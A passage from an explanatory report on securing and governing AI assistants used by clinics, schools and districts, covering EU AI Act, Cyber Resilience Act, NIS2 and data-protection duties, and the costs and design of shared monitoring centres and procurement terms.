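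A small operator, such as a clinic, can follow some of this advice without help. It can list its devices, do the four-question exercise, practise with paper forms, give each person a login and decide who may switch the assistant off. These steps overlap with the minimum standard that experts proposed for Tanzania's hospitals. The clinic would need the district office for signed logs, alert rules, restoring software and reviewing suppliers. Neither the clinic nor the district could run red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, or watch for alerts at night.

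### Who is legally responsible

The parties involved are usually the developer who trains the model, the supplier who builds and sells a product with it, and the operator who uses the product. Their duties depend on which law applies, and one organisation can hold more than one role.

The EU AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, which is usually the supplier. An operator counts as a deployer and has lighter duties, but it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A district that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for emergency triage could therefore take on duties that it expected a supplier to bear. The act also applies to companies outside the EU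 that sell AI there, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

According to NCSC-IE, the act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life and to resist outsiders who exploit flaws to change their use, answers or performance. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them.

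| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the act, including some in education | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so suppliers shouldn't count on another extension. High-risk systems already in use on these dates generally fall under the act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, which had until August 2030 to comply under the original act.

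An AI tutor is likely to be high-risk if it grades pupils or decides what they learn next, but may not be if it only explains fractions. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device is usually high-risk. A crop-advice line probably isn't, so the cybersecurity requirement wouldn't protect the farmers who use it. The rules for farm machinery are less clear. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says that machines with AI now need to meet only their own safety rules, whereas the National Law Review lists machinery among the products with the 2028 date. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which rules it follows.

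The AI Act already requires operators to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Once the high-risk rules apply, operators must also make sure that the people who oversee high-risk systems are competent.

From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The act's main rules apply from December 2027. It exempts medical devices, because they have their own rules, and most free software that nobody sells. A district that installs a free model server itself may therefore have no manufacturer required to fix its flaws.

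NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services, requires the operators it covers to manage cyber risks, give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. It mostly covers organisations with at least 50 staff or a turnover above €10 million, so it may apply to the health authority that runs a village clinic but not to the clinic itself. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but Ireland had not done so when NCSC-IE published its assessment in June 2026.

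If patient data leaks, the EU's data protection law requires the operator to report the breach, normally within 72 hours of learning about it. A supplier that handles the data for the operator must inform the operator without undue delay. Because the operator has its own deadline to meet, it has reason to set a shorter one for the supplier in the contract.

Rwanda's 2021 data protection law gives operators 48 hours to notify the national supervisory authority of a data breach. It also restricts storing personal data abroad without authorisation, which favours clinics that process records locally. In Canada, a proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, and the PowerSchool cases were handled under privacy law. Schools remained responsible for pupils' data under that law even though they used an outside company.

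Patients who are harmed may also seek compensation. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, and member states must apply them to products sold after 9 December 2026. A patient could claim against the manufacturer of a faulty assistant, but a developer who gives a model away non-commercially would generally be exempt. A clinic that ignored a warning to patch could still be sued for negligence under national law.

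### Shared support and its cost

Watching alerts around the clock takes 168 hours a week. That is 4.2 full-time posts of 40 hours, or at least five with cover for holidays and illness, so three technicians can't do it. Ten districts with 200 nodes each could share a team of five, which is half a post per district. If a post costs $15,000 a year, each district would pay $7,500, or $37.50 per node. With the 160 rule, the team would handle fewer than three false alarms a day from all 2,000 nodes.

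Such a centre would be an attractive target. If its staff could log in to all 2,000 nodes, one stolen password might expose ten districts. CISA recommends that equipment send data out to AI systems so that the systems don't need permanent access to the equipment. Monitoring can work the same way, with nodes sending their logs to the centre. The centre then phones a local technician, who decides whether to isolate a node. This is slower at night, so the centre could also be allowed to cut a node's outside connections, but not to read or change anything on it.

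Shared procurement terms cost less because one lawyer can write them for many buyers. They should require suppliers to report breaches by a fixed deadline, provide a list of software components, limit what they do with the data and delete it when the contract ends. CISA adds that operators should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether a product works without a constant connection to the supplier. Buyers still have to enforce the terms, as PowerSchool's late notice to its customers showed. Several districts that buy together can convincingly threaten to leave a supplier, which a single school can't.

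The World Bank supports national response teams, which help organisations to prevent and handle cyberattacks. It says it helped to establish teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic and to upgrade Rwanda's. It also offers contingency financing for incidents and plans to include security and data protection requirements in its digital funding agreements with countries. This money goes through governments, so a ministry has to pass some of it on before a clinic benefits. Equipment grants also often end while salaries still have to be paid, and salaries are most of the cost of a monitoring team.

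There is little evidence that such support reduces harm. The World Bank lists the teams it helped to create but gives no figures on how quickly they respond or how many attacks they stop. It also credits nearly two decades of support with helping Ghana lead its region in the 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index. That index scores laws, institutions and training, which a country can improve without having fewer break-ins.

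Warnings from central teams help only if the recipients have the time and skill to act on them. The Medicare portal stayed online for days after OpenAI's email, and warnings to the owners of exposed imaging servers did little lasting good. A region with little money may therefore gain more from a fourth technician than from a monitoring centre.

Funders could test this cheaply by having five districts join a shared centre six months before another five. They could run the same surprise drill in all ten and compare how long each district took to isolate a node and return to normal service.
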